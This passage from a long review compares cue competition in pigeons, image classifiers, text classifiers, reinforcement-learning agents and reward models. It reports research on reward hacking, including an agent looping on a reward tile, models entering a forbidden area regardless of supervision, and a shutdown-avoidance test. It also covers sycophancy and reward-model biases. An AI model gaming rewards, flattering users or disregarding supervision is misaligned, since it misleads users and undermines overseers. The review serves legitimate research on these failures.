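| Perfect cue alone | Empty circles in place of all four imperfect cues | 79.9% |
| Cue conflict | Perfect cue for one category, three imperfect cues for the other | 76.4% |
| Imperfect cues alone | An empty circle in place of the perfect cue | 58.3% |

The conflict test score is the percentage of choices that followed the perfect cue. On average, about three in four choices did, even though three other cues conflicted with it.

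Castro's birds scored 13.5 points lower with the perfect cue alone than on training stimuli, which suggests that they were also using some imperfect cues. Some of the drop may also have occurred because a ring with four empty circles looked strange to them. Sutton and Roberts describe an experiment by Grant and MacDonald (1986) in which pigeons trained with compound stimuli did worse when they saw a single element, although a single element should have been easier to attend to.

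The test with one missing cue removed useful information and added an empty circle at the same time, so it cannot show whether the birds did worse because they lost the information or because the stimulus looked strange. A better control would replace the one misleading circle with an empty one. The birds would then lose nothing that helped them, so if they still did worse, the strangeness of the stimulus would have to be the reason.

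With the imperfect cues alone, the birds scored only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Castro and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (*t* = 2.33, *p* = 0.03), but with six birds that *p* value is correct only for a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.07, so the group result is fairly weak evidence that the birds could use these cues by themselves.

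### From choices to attention weights

To estimate how much each bird relied on each cue, Castro and colleagues used the *generalized context model*, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky introduced in the 1980s. In this model, a learner remembers every training example and classifies a new stimulus by its similarity to those examples.

The calculation starts with the distance between a new stimulus *x* and a remembered one *y*:

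distance = *w*₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + *w*₅|*x*₅ − *y*₅|

Here *x*₁ is the colour at the first position, which can be coded as 1 for the category A colour and 0 for the category B colour. The *attention weights* *w*₁ to *w*₅ determine how much a difference at each position matters, and they add up to 1. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = e^(−*c* × distance)

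A larger *c* means that the learner distinguishes more sharply between stimuli. Castro and colleagues fixed it at 3. If *S*(A) is the new stimulus's total similarity to the remembered examples of category A, and *S*(B) its total similarity to those of category B, the probability of choosing A is

*b* × *S*(A) / [*b* × *S*(A) + (1 − *b*) × *S*(B)],

where *b* is the bird's general preference for answering A. With no preference, *b* is one half and drops out.

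Suppose a conflict stimulus has the perfect cue for A and three imperfect cues for B. If a bird weights only the perfect cue, the stimulus is at distance 0 from all four A examples and distance 1 from all four B examples. *S*(A) is then 4 and *S*(B) is 4e⁻³, or about 0.2, so the bird should choose A about 95 per cent of the time. If it weights all five cues equally, *S*(A) is about 0.99 and *S*(B) about 1.04, so it should choose A about 49 per cent of the time.

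The researchers started from each bird's choices and used a computer to search for the weights that brought the model's predictions closest to those choices.

They then summarised each set of weights by its *entropy*, which measures how evenly the weights are spread:

entropy = −(*w*₁ log *w*₁ + … + *w*₅ log *w*₅) / log 5

This score is 0 if one cue has all the weight and 1 if all five are weighted equally. An even split between two cues gives 0.43, between three cues 0.68, and between four cues 0.86. The birds' scores in the final tests ranged from 0 to 0.87, although all six had met the same standard of accuracy.

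Entropy does not show which cue a bird relied on. Birds 37W and 48W each had an entropy of 0 in an early test while relying entirely on one of the imperfect cues.

Fixing *c* also affects the results. With *c* at 3 and the coding above, a bird that weighted all five cues equally should get only about 78 per cent of the training stimuli right, but the real birds got about 90 per cent or more. A bird that relied on the perfect cue but sometimes pecked the wrong button could also appear to spread its attention across several cues, because the model doesn't account separately for careless errors. The entropies are probably good enough to rank the birds, but I would be cautious about reading a weight of 0.3 as 30 per cent of a bird's attention.

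### Where the birds pecked

Pigeons tend to peck at what they are looking at, so the location of their pecks offers a second measure. Castro and Wasserman's *Pigeons' Tracking of Relevant Attributes in Categorization Learning* (2014) proposed *peck tracking* as a measure of attention, similar to tracking a person's eye movements. In that experiment and several later ones, pigeons pecked more at the useful parts of a stimulus as their choices improved. However, the other parts were useless, and the birds had to peck at one part or another.

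Castro, Savic and colleagues had obtained a different result with the model in *Selective and distributed attention in human and pigeon category learning* (2020), which used a similar task with one perfect cue and six imperfect ones. Most human adults put all their weight on a single cue, while pigeons tended to spread theirs over several. The 2026 experiment applied both measures to the same birds.

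| Bird | Days to reach 90% correct | Followed the perfect cue in conflict tests | Pecks at the perfect cue | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48W | 19 | Mostly | 85% in final tests | 0 |
| 56Y | 5 | 94% | 90% by session 4 | 0.22 |
| 37W | 19 | Mostly | 61% in final tests | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| 30Y | 5 | 85% | 25% in session 5 | 0.70 |
| 56B | 17 | 53% | Never above 20% | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| 17R | 36 | 36% | None | 0.49 to 0.87 |

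A bird that scattered its pecks evenly over the whole stimulus area would hit any one position about 7 per cent of the time.

The measures broadly agree. The two birds with the lowest entropies aimed most of their pecks at the perfect cue, and the two that pecked it least also followed it least in the conflict tests. Results from three of the birds make it hard to accept Castro and colleagues' stronger conclusion that peck locations align "precisely" with the birds' choices.

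Bird 30Y followed the perfect cue in 85 per cent of conflict trials, and got 83 per cent right when that cue appeared alone. But only about a quarter of his pecks landed on it, so anyone judging by the pecks alone would have underestimated how much it controlled his choices.

Bird 17R never pecked the perfect cue and pecked mostly at two imperfect ones at the bottom of the ring. Using only those two, she could have got at most 75 per cent of the training stimuli right, but she got 90 per cent. She must therefore have used at least one cue that she seldom or never pecked. Castro and colleagues also think she probably combined the perfect cue with some of the others, because she did worse when the perfect cue was missing.

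The measures disagreed in the opposite direction for 56Y in her first test, on the third day. She was already pecking mainly at the perfect cue, got every trial right when it appeared alone, and was at chance without it, but the model gave her an entropy of 0.72. Castro and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar test stimuli had briefly diverted her attention. The disagreement could also be noise, since each test session included only four trials with the perfect cue alone and eight with only the imperfect cues. A bird that guesses will get all four right one time in sixteen. Bird 30Y got four out of four with the perfect cue alone in one session and two out of four in the next test, two days later.

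Pecks at a cue are useful evidence that a pigeon is attending to it, but poor evidence that the pigeon is ignoring other cues, because it can see a circle, for example, without pecking it.

### What the average hides

In the conflict test, four birds mostly followed the perfect cue, one scored close to chance, and one usually followed the imperfect cues, so the average of 76.4 per cent does not describe a typical bird. Because the birds varied so much, the 17-point difference between the group's conflict and training scores was not statistically significant.

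Some of this variation may have come from the stimuli, since the six birds did not all see the same pictures. The researchers trained two birds on each of three sets of stimuli, with the perfect cue in a different place in each set, so that no position or colour was favoured overall. However, Reynolds's two birds saw the same stimuli and still differed.

Because of these differences, birds with equal scores could respond differently if the cues changed. Castro and colleagues predict that a bird focused on the perfect cue would have more trouble if that cue became unreliable and the weak cues became reliable. They also predict that a bird that spread its attention over weak cues would be quicker to notice a new and better one. They have not tested either prediction in these birds.

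### Did the tests change the birds?

Each bird also had a single test session whenever it reached certain levels of accuracy on the way to 90 per cent. Bird 37W trained for eight days before its first test and bird 48W for six, and neither pecked the perfect cue in that time. Both began to peck it after their early tests. Their scores with the perfect cue alone were very low at first but rose to 100 per cent by the last of these tests, while their scores with only the imperfect cues fell from about 70 per cent to chance.

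Castro and colleagues suggest that the test trials were crucial in shifting these two birds to the perfect cue. The food on those trials could not have directly taught the birds which cue to use, because they got it whatever they chose. But a single coloured circle among four empty ones is conspicuous, and seeing it alone may have led the birds to notice it in later training.

The evidence that the tests led Bird 48W to change her method is mostly the timing. She had been relying on a single imperfect cue, which could never have earned her more than 75 per cent, so she had to change at some point to reach 90 per cent. The ordinary training that continued between the tests may have been enough to cause the change. Bird 17R saw the same kinds of test trial and never started pecking the perfect cue. To find out whether the tests made the difference, an experimenter would need a second group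 of pigeons that had no tests until they reached 90 per cent.

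## Separating correlated cues in neural networks

Experimenters can recombine cues for a neural network much as they do for a pigeon, but they can train hundreds of networks, whereas Castro's group trained six birds. The best-known tests of networks used photographs.

### Texture against shape

In an ordinary photograph, an object's shape and texture match, since something shaped like a cat usually has fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with *style transfer*, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 object images with 48 texture images to make 1,280 conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, then sorted the conflict images into 16 categories.

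The researchers also tried removing texture altogether. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but they had never seen a line drawing in training and may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. Conflict images look more like photographs, which should reduce the problem.

The researchers scored each subject by

shape score = *N*(shape) / [*N*(shape) + *N*(texture)],

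where *N*(shape) is the number of images the subject sorted by shape and *N*(texture) the number it sorted by texture. The score ignores answers that fit neither.

| Subject | Shape score |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Training on different images could reverse the networks' preference for texture. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape score of 81 per cent.

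A modified network that could only add up evidence from patches 9 pixels wide put the right category among its first five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers trained and tested it on repainted photographs, the figure fell to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary photographs therefore does fairly little to make a network use overall shape.

### Problems with the texture test

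Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict images favoured texture. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so each image contained much more of the texture cue than of the shape cue. The repainting also carried over colours and pieces of outline from the texture picture. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have pushed them towards shape.

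Burgert and colleagues instead weakened or removed one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them, reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Subject | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
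|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on *local shape*, the structure that only the finer shuffling destroys. Newer training methods reduced this reliance considerably. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

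However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18 per cent of the shape. A network could rely heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. The shuffling also creates sharp edges between squares, which, as they acknowledge, could impair a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape. Their results are good evidence that the older ResNet-50 needed local structure, but weaker evidence that it did not need texture.

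Networks of the same type also relied on different cues when trained on different kinds of image. Those trained on ordinary photographs depended most on shape, those trained on medical images were more sensitive to colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to texture. Texture bias is therefore better understood as a result of particular training than as a fixed trait of convolutional networks.

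In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise. When 88 people tried to name the shapes and textures, they agreed poorly about the textures (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With all their trained categories available as answers, standard convolutional networks named the shape in 4 per cent of images, the texture in 21 per cent, and neither in most of them.

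The shape score doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at texture but no better at shape. They prefer to measure sensitivity to each cue separately, with cleaner images from 20 categories. On those images, the convolutional networks averaged 46 per cent for shape and 63 per cent for texture.

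Researchers still use the older score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applied it to networks whose training imitated the development of human sight. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also used conflict images, and found that standard vision networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with language guidance moved markedly towards shape. Researchers need separate figures for shape and texture to tell whether a change like this comes from better use of shape.

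Models that accept both pictures and text allow a conflict between the two. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the researchers gave models two slightly different indications of the same quantity, a picture of a ruler and a range stated in words. They first measured how large a model's errors were with each cue alone. If the picture alone produces errors with variance *V*(picture), and the words alone *V*(words), an ideal observer should give the picture a weight of

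[1/*V*(picture)] / [1/*V*(picture) + 1/*V*(words)].

The ideal weight on the picture ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 across the models, and the actual weight from 0.01 to 0.49, so some models almost ignored the picture. But when a clear picture conflicted with an expectation the models had learned in training, such as the usual colour of an object, they named the colour actually shown in 64 to 79 per cent of cases.

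### Cues that predict equally well

A network trained on ImageNet might rely on texture more than on other cues because texture predicts the category better or because it is more salient. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) removed the first possibility by making every cue a perfect predictor of the category.

Suppose three shapes and three colours form a grid of nine combinations. The training set contains only the three on the diagonal, for example red squares in category 1, green ellipses in category 2 and blue triangles in category 3. The six off-diagonal combinations are conflict tests, because their shape and colour belong to different categories. A network that puts a red triangle in category 1 is following colour, and one that puts it in category 3 is following shape.

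Scimeca and colleagues scored each network over the whole grid, once for each cue. With three values per cue, a network that follows only colour gets nine out of nine when scored by colour and three out of nine when scored by shape, because the two cues agree in the three cells on the diagonal. A score of 33.3 per cent therefore indicates that the network does not use the cue.

In one set of experiments, networks could use colour, shape, size or orientation to predict the category. All three types of network relied mostly on colour, which scored close to 100 per cent. A simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer used essentially nothing else, while a ResNet also used some size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour did not predict the category, the networks relied mainly on size.

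With photographs of faces, networks could use ethnicity, gender or age, and generally preferred them in that order. No single cue fully explained their performance on the diagonal, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had also found a cue nobody had labelled, which can happen even when every known cue predicts the label equally well.

### Measuring the strength of features in text

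A 2026 project applied the same design to language models and 37 features of text. In one case, all the code in the training set had Spanish text and all the prose was in English. The researcher trained a classifier to tell code from prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language.

The 37 features included language, emotional tone, hedging, a random string of characters, lying, and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim). They form 666 pairs, 663 of which could fill all four cells of a grid. The researcher trained on each diagonal in turn, for a total of 1,326 contests. For the example above, the training data in the second contest consists of English code and Spanish prose.

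One language model wrote the passages and another checked each feature separately. Both classes drew on the same topics to keep topic from being an extra cue. The researcher then made classifiers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two main ways. *Fine-tuning* trained the whole model further until it gave the right label. A *linear probe* learned to predict the label from the model's internal activations, without changing the model.

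If *P* is the probability that a classifier follows feature A when A and B conflict, its log-odds are

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)].

This is 0 when the classifier is equally likely to follow either feature, and about 3 when it follows A 95 per cent of the time. The researcher averaged the log-odds over the two conflict cells, then looked for a single *strength* for each feature such that

average log-odds ≈ strength(A) − strength(B).

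Chess ratings work in a similar way, with one number per player and a prediction for every match.

To check the ratings, the researcher left out each pair in turn, recalculated the ratings, and used them to predict that pair's winner. The predictions were right for 92.4 per cent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with probes. If A beat B and B beat C, A almost always beat C.

Averaging log-odds over the two conflict cells would make a classifier that requires both features look like a tie, because it follows A in one cell and B in the other, and the log-odds cancel. This seems to have been uncommon, since the median difference between the cells was 1.3, while decisive contests had margins of 5 to 20.

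Strong features included language and *leetspeak*, which replaces letters with digits throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on examples where the lies also differ in style may therefore learn the style instead. In one test of lying against emotional tone, the researcher strengthened the lies until every sentence was false. The fine-tuned classifier still grouped a calm passage about clockwork engines under the Atlantic driving the tides with the calm, truthful passages.

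Making the weaker feature more intense moved the fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 units of log-odds on average, enough to change which feature won in 58 per cent of near-ties. It moved the probes by only about 0.2. The ranking of the features also differed somewhat between the two methods, so a feature's strength depends on how the classifier learns as well as on the text.

The sycophancy result is ambiguous because the sycophantic replies all agreed with a false claim and the honest ones all corrected it. A classifier that appeared to detect sycophancy could have been detecting either agreement or falsehood.

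#### Changing the winner

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned classifier rely more on that feature if it had previously favoured a competing one. For example, one prompt told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they used and to ignore everything else. However, the classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. With a larger model of 27 billion parameters, naming worked even for lying. Naming the feature had almost no effect on probes.

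Reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changed which one the model learned. A model fine-tuned on passages that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad learned mood, but one fine-tuned on passages that were either confident and sad or hedged and happy learned confidence. Whether a model learned sycophancy or hedging also depended on the direction of the correlation. The researcher could not explain these cases. Giving each feature a single number for its strength cannot predict them, because that number should be the same in both directions.

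Adding training examples in which the cues conflicted also helped. The number of such examples mattered more than their proportion. When the researcher added all the examples from one conflict cell, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the remaining cell right in 69 per cent of cases. Most failures involved behaviours such as lying, where the gap in strength between the features was largest. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared spurious correlations of 10 and 90 per cent and found that models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation. No training method was best on every task.

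#### How far to trust the ratings

The ranking was similar in models from other companies, and on an earlier set of 21 features it also largely predicted what reward models learned. But it held only partly when six features competed at once, and real training data contain far more than two correlated features.

An AI system carried out most of the experiments under human direction. The researcher did not review the code in detail and had only spot-checked the passages, which were the biggest worry. The researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80 per cent chance of being right. That seems reasonable, since many contests support the general pattern of strong surface features and weak safety-related ones, while the rank of any one feature could depend on how the passages were written.

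### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that uses the wrong cue gives a wrong label, but an agent that acts over many steps can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the agent's failure *goal misgeneralisation*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with the video game CoinRun.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run through levels, avoid enemies and reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

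Moving the coin showed that the coin itself had little control over where the agent went, but not which other cue did. The agent might have learned to keep moving right or to look for the wall, and a further test would be needed to tell these apart.

The failure became less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level also learned to collect coins anywhere else. Even this narrow range includes levels in which reaching the coin and reaching the end require different moves.

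If such levels are rare, an agent that ignores them loses little reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training that instead tries to limit the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result in any situation. This training made the failure less common but did not always prevent it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an element test of colour and shape. Each agent learned to find one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. One object might share only the trained object's colour, and the other only its shape. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 mazes for each.

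Like the features of text, the objects fitted a simple rating system, with one score per object. For 89.7 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Some agents were then trained on a different goal but kept some of their preference for the first, so an agent's last training goal may be a poor guide to what it will pursue.

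#### Language-model agents

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds. Each world had a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what its designers wanted. The visible reward left out part of what they wanted, whereas in CoinRun the reward was right but the training levels were too uniform.

In a boat race, the intended task was to go round a circuit, but the boat earned reward for entering tiles marked with arrows. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one of these tiles without progressing round the track, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. In another environment, all four models took a short cut through a forbidden area whether or not a supervisor was present, so the supervisor's presence had little effect on their behaviour.

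These tests are weaker evidence about what the models had learned in training, because the prompts did not explain the goal. Çağatan and Zhao checked whether this mattered by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 48 without that instruction. The unclear task therefore explained part of the failure, but probably not all of it.

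A good score could also mislead. One world tested whether agents would avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well there because it walked straight on to the tile that could interrupt it, but in its written reasoning it described the tile as an item to pick up. The hidden score could not distinguish this mistake from a willingness to accept interruption.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar problem in four games with deliberate loopholes. Models learned to exploit the loopholes through reinforcement learning, and this behavior carried over to new tasks.

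### Editing one property of an answer

Reward models suit this kind of experiment because they give every answer a number. A tester can write a short and a long version of the same answer and calculate

effect of length = *r*(long) − *r*(short).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences, an effect of 1 means that the reward model gives the longer version about a 73 per cent chance of being better.

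It is difficult to vary the length of an answer while keeping its quality the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between length and reward reflects the extra information that longer answers often contain. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against the length of answers that people preferred. A rising curve in such a plot cannot separate the effect of length from that of better content.

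Controlled rewrites come closer to separating correlated cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses longer and shorter versions of answers to find how a reward model responds to length, then adjusts the model to reduce the effect. *CoLD* (2025) applies the same idea to models that score the steps of mathematical solutions, where correctness is easier to hold fixed. It analyzes how the score would change if a step's length changed but its correctness did not.

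Rewriting can also alter tone or clarity by accident. A useful sham control would be to rewrite an answer at its original length.

Length is one of many possible cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, markers for bold text and words repeated from the question. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine further candidates. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with invented content and answers with redundant spaces, a cue that researchers would be unlikely to test for first.

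Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also showed more of the other bias. Developers who reduce the effect of length therefore need to test for sycophancy again.

Researchers can check whether such tests work by planting a bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) added the words "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80 per cent of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20 per cent. A reward model that relied only on those words would choose correctly four times out of five. The paper then counted how often the phrase appeared in answers from models trained with each reward model.

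*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested reward models on answers that were flattering but wrong, and on natural ones. On the natural answers, a standard reward model was generally the least accurate of the models compared, particularly when its training data contained a lot of planted flattery. This is what one would expect if it had come to depend on flattery.

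### A sycophancy test with four cells

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to judge claims by whether they are true, but suspects that it agrees with whatever the user believes. The developer collects 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and asks about each claim in two separate conversations. The user says they believe the claim in one conversation and doubt it in the other, and the wording is otherwise identical. The invented figures below give the percentage of conversations in which the assistant says the claim is true.

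| | User believes it | User doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | 98% | 70% |
| **Claim is false** | 45% | 3% |

When users are right, the assistant accepts 98 per cent of true claims and rejects 97 per cent of false ones, so its average accuracy is 97.5 per cent. That falls to 62.5 per cent when users are wrong. If 95 per cent of users are right, its overall accuracy is still nearly 96 per cent.

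The developer can measure the control exerted by each cue by changing it while holding the other fixed:

- Changing the claim from false to true raises acceptance by 53 points when the user believes it and by 67 points when the user doubts it, an average of 60.
- Changing the user from doubt to belief raises acceptance by 28 points for true claims and by 42 points for false ones, an average of 35.

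This invented assistant uses both cues but relies more on the truth. Every hint in Young's hint experiments pointed to a wrong answer, so those experiments correspond only to the bottom-left cell.

Some of the effect of the user's opinion may be reasonable, since a user's belief is evidence when the assistant doesn't know the answer. To allow for this, the developer should also ask about each claim without giving a user's opinion. Suppose the assistant then accepts 8 per cent of the false claims, compared with 45 per cent when the user believes them. Most of the increase is on claims that the assistant would otherwise have rejected. It would be better still to use only claims that the assistant judges correctly every time when asked repeatedly without an opinion.

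The developer could also have the user mention that a stranger believes the claim. If the stranger's belief changes the answers as much as the user's does, the assistant may be treating opinions in general as evidence. If only the user's belief has a large effect, a tendency to please the user is more likely.

With 100 claims in each cell, a figure of 45 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to detect the large effects in this example, but detecting a difference of two or three points would take many more claims.

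A tester can easily change what a user says, but separating the truth from what graders believe is harder. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a model trained on them may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. Only code that would fool the engineer can distinguish the two, so the tester needs a way to check whether the code works that doesn't rely on the engineer's judgment.

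### Differences between random seeds

Castro's six pigeons reached the same accuracy by relying on different cues. Networks that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that determines their initial weights and often the order of their training examples, can also rely on different cues.

The networks in the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues varied much less than the pigeons. The researchers trained each kind of network ten times from different starting weights, and the order of preference among the cues stayed almost the same. The feed-forward networks varied somewhat more on faces, but their ranking of the cues stayed the same. The kind of network made more difference than the starting weights, since the ResNet used several cues while the others used almost only colour.

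In the 2026 experiments on text, the result was less predictable when two features were about equally strong, and repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which one the model relied on. In about 40 per cent of these fine-tuning runs, the model used neither feature and gave nearly every input the same label. The pigeons in the experiment by Lea and colleagues coped better with cues of similar salience.

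The comparison with pigeons is rough, because Castro's birds had different histories and did not all see the same stimuli, while the networks differed only in their random seeds. Still, it suggests that if one cue is much more salient than the rest, a test on one network is probably a good guide to others trained in the same way, but that if two cues are nearly equal in strength, the developer has to test each trained model, including a new version trained on the same data.

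## Learning rules that predict which cue wins

The experiments described so far measured which cue a learner relied on after training. Psychologists have also tried to predict this before training, from how noticeable each cue is and how often it comes with reward. Their best-known rule came from experiments on *conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. Engineers use almost the same rule to train simple networks.

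### Three findings from conditioning

In *overshadowing*, a strong cue keeps an animal from learning about a weaker one presented with it. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, described several cases in dogs. In one, his colleague Palladin touched a dog's skin and chilled it at the same time, just before acid entered its mouth. The dog came to salivate at the combination. When Palladin tested each cue alone, the dog salivated at the touch but not at the cold.

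Strength mattered within a single sense too. Another colleague, Zeliony, trained a dog with a whistle and a tone that sounded equally loud to people, and each then drew 19 drops of saliva in a minute. When he combined the whistle with a weaker tone, the whistle alone drew seven drops in half a minute and the weaker tone drew one. Pavlov reports that an ineffective cue easily became a powerful one if it was trained separately, so the dogs could learn about the weak cues.

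In *blocking*, earlier training with one cue reduces learning about a cue added later. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came just before an electric shock. He then added a light to the noise before each shock. When he later presented the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Rats trained only with the noise and light together did learn to fear the light.

vom Saal (1967), in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, found the same effect in a task closer to training a classifier. In the final stage of training, 24 pigeons got food for pecking a pale red key while a tone played, but not for pecking a pale green key while a noise played. Birds that had already learned to use the colours were later less sensitive to the sounds than birds with no earlier training. The other two groups of birds helped to rule out the possibility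 that any earlier training at all would have had this effect. In smaller experiments, vom Saal trained birds on the sounds first, but could not show conclusively that this blocked learning about the colours.

The third finding is *relative validity*. In 1968, Allan Wagner and colleagues gave two groups of animals the same compound stimuli, A with X and B with X, but rewarded the groups differently.

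| | True discrimination | Pseudodiscrimination |
|---|---|---|
| **A with X** | Always rewarded | Rewarded half the time |
| **B with X** | Never rewarded | Rewarded half the time |
| **X overall** | Rewarded half the time | Rewarded half the time |

X came with reward equally often in both groups, but animals in the first group responded to it less. How much the animals learned about X depended on whether a better predictor was available.

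### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule to explain such results. Each cue has an *associative strength*, *V*, which represents how strongly the animal expects reward when the cue appears. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*).

- Δ*V*ᵢ is the change in the strength of cue *i*.
- *α*ᵢ is the salience of that cue, between 0 and 1.
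- *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, so it can differ between rewarded and unrewarded trials.
- *λ* is the total strength that the outcome can support. It is 0 if no reward comes.
- Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present on the trial.

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. All the cues on a trial share one error, so they compete.

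Suppose two cues with saliences of 0.4 and 0.1 always appear together before a reward, with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1. Both start at zero, so the first error is 1 and the cues gain 0.4 and 0.1. The second error is 0.5, so they gain 0.2 and 0.05.

| Trials completed | Strong cue | Weak cue | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
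| Many | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the weak cue were trained alone, its strength would climb slowly towards 1. Overshadowing is the gap between 1 and 0.2. The strong cue also loses some strength, since it too would have reached 1 alone. Pavlov's measurements fit this less well, because he found that a compound nearly always had the same effect as its stronger part.

This rule predicts blocking. If the first cue already has a strength of 1 when the second is added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the second cue gains no strength however many trials follow. If the first cue had reached only 0.6, the two cues would share the remaining 0.4 in proportion to their salience.

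Predicting relative validity requires the extra assumption that A, B and X are equally salient. In the true discrimination, the strengths of A and X must add up to 1, and those of B and X to 0. X is present on every trial, so its strength changes by the same amount whenever A's or B's does, and so stays equal to their sum. The only values that fit are 2/3 for A, −1/3 for B and 1/3 for X. A negative strength means the cue signals the absence of reward.

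In the pseudodiscrimination, if *β* is the same with and without reward, each compound's strength averages 1/2, with A and B at 1/6 each and X at 1/3. X has the same strength in the true discrimination, so the rule wrongly predicts no difference in responding to X. If *β* is twice as large on rewarded trials, each compound averages 2/3 and X rises to 4/9, so the predicted difference is in the right direction. Under either assumption, A ends up stronger than X in the true discrimination and weaker than X in the pseudodiscrimination.

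### The same rule in a linear network

The output of a linear network is a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Training it to reduce the squared error, ½(*λ* − Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)², changes each weight by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *β**x*ᵢ(*λ* − Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ).

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this method in 1960. Each input contributes *V*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ to the output, and multiplying both sides by *x*ᵢ gives

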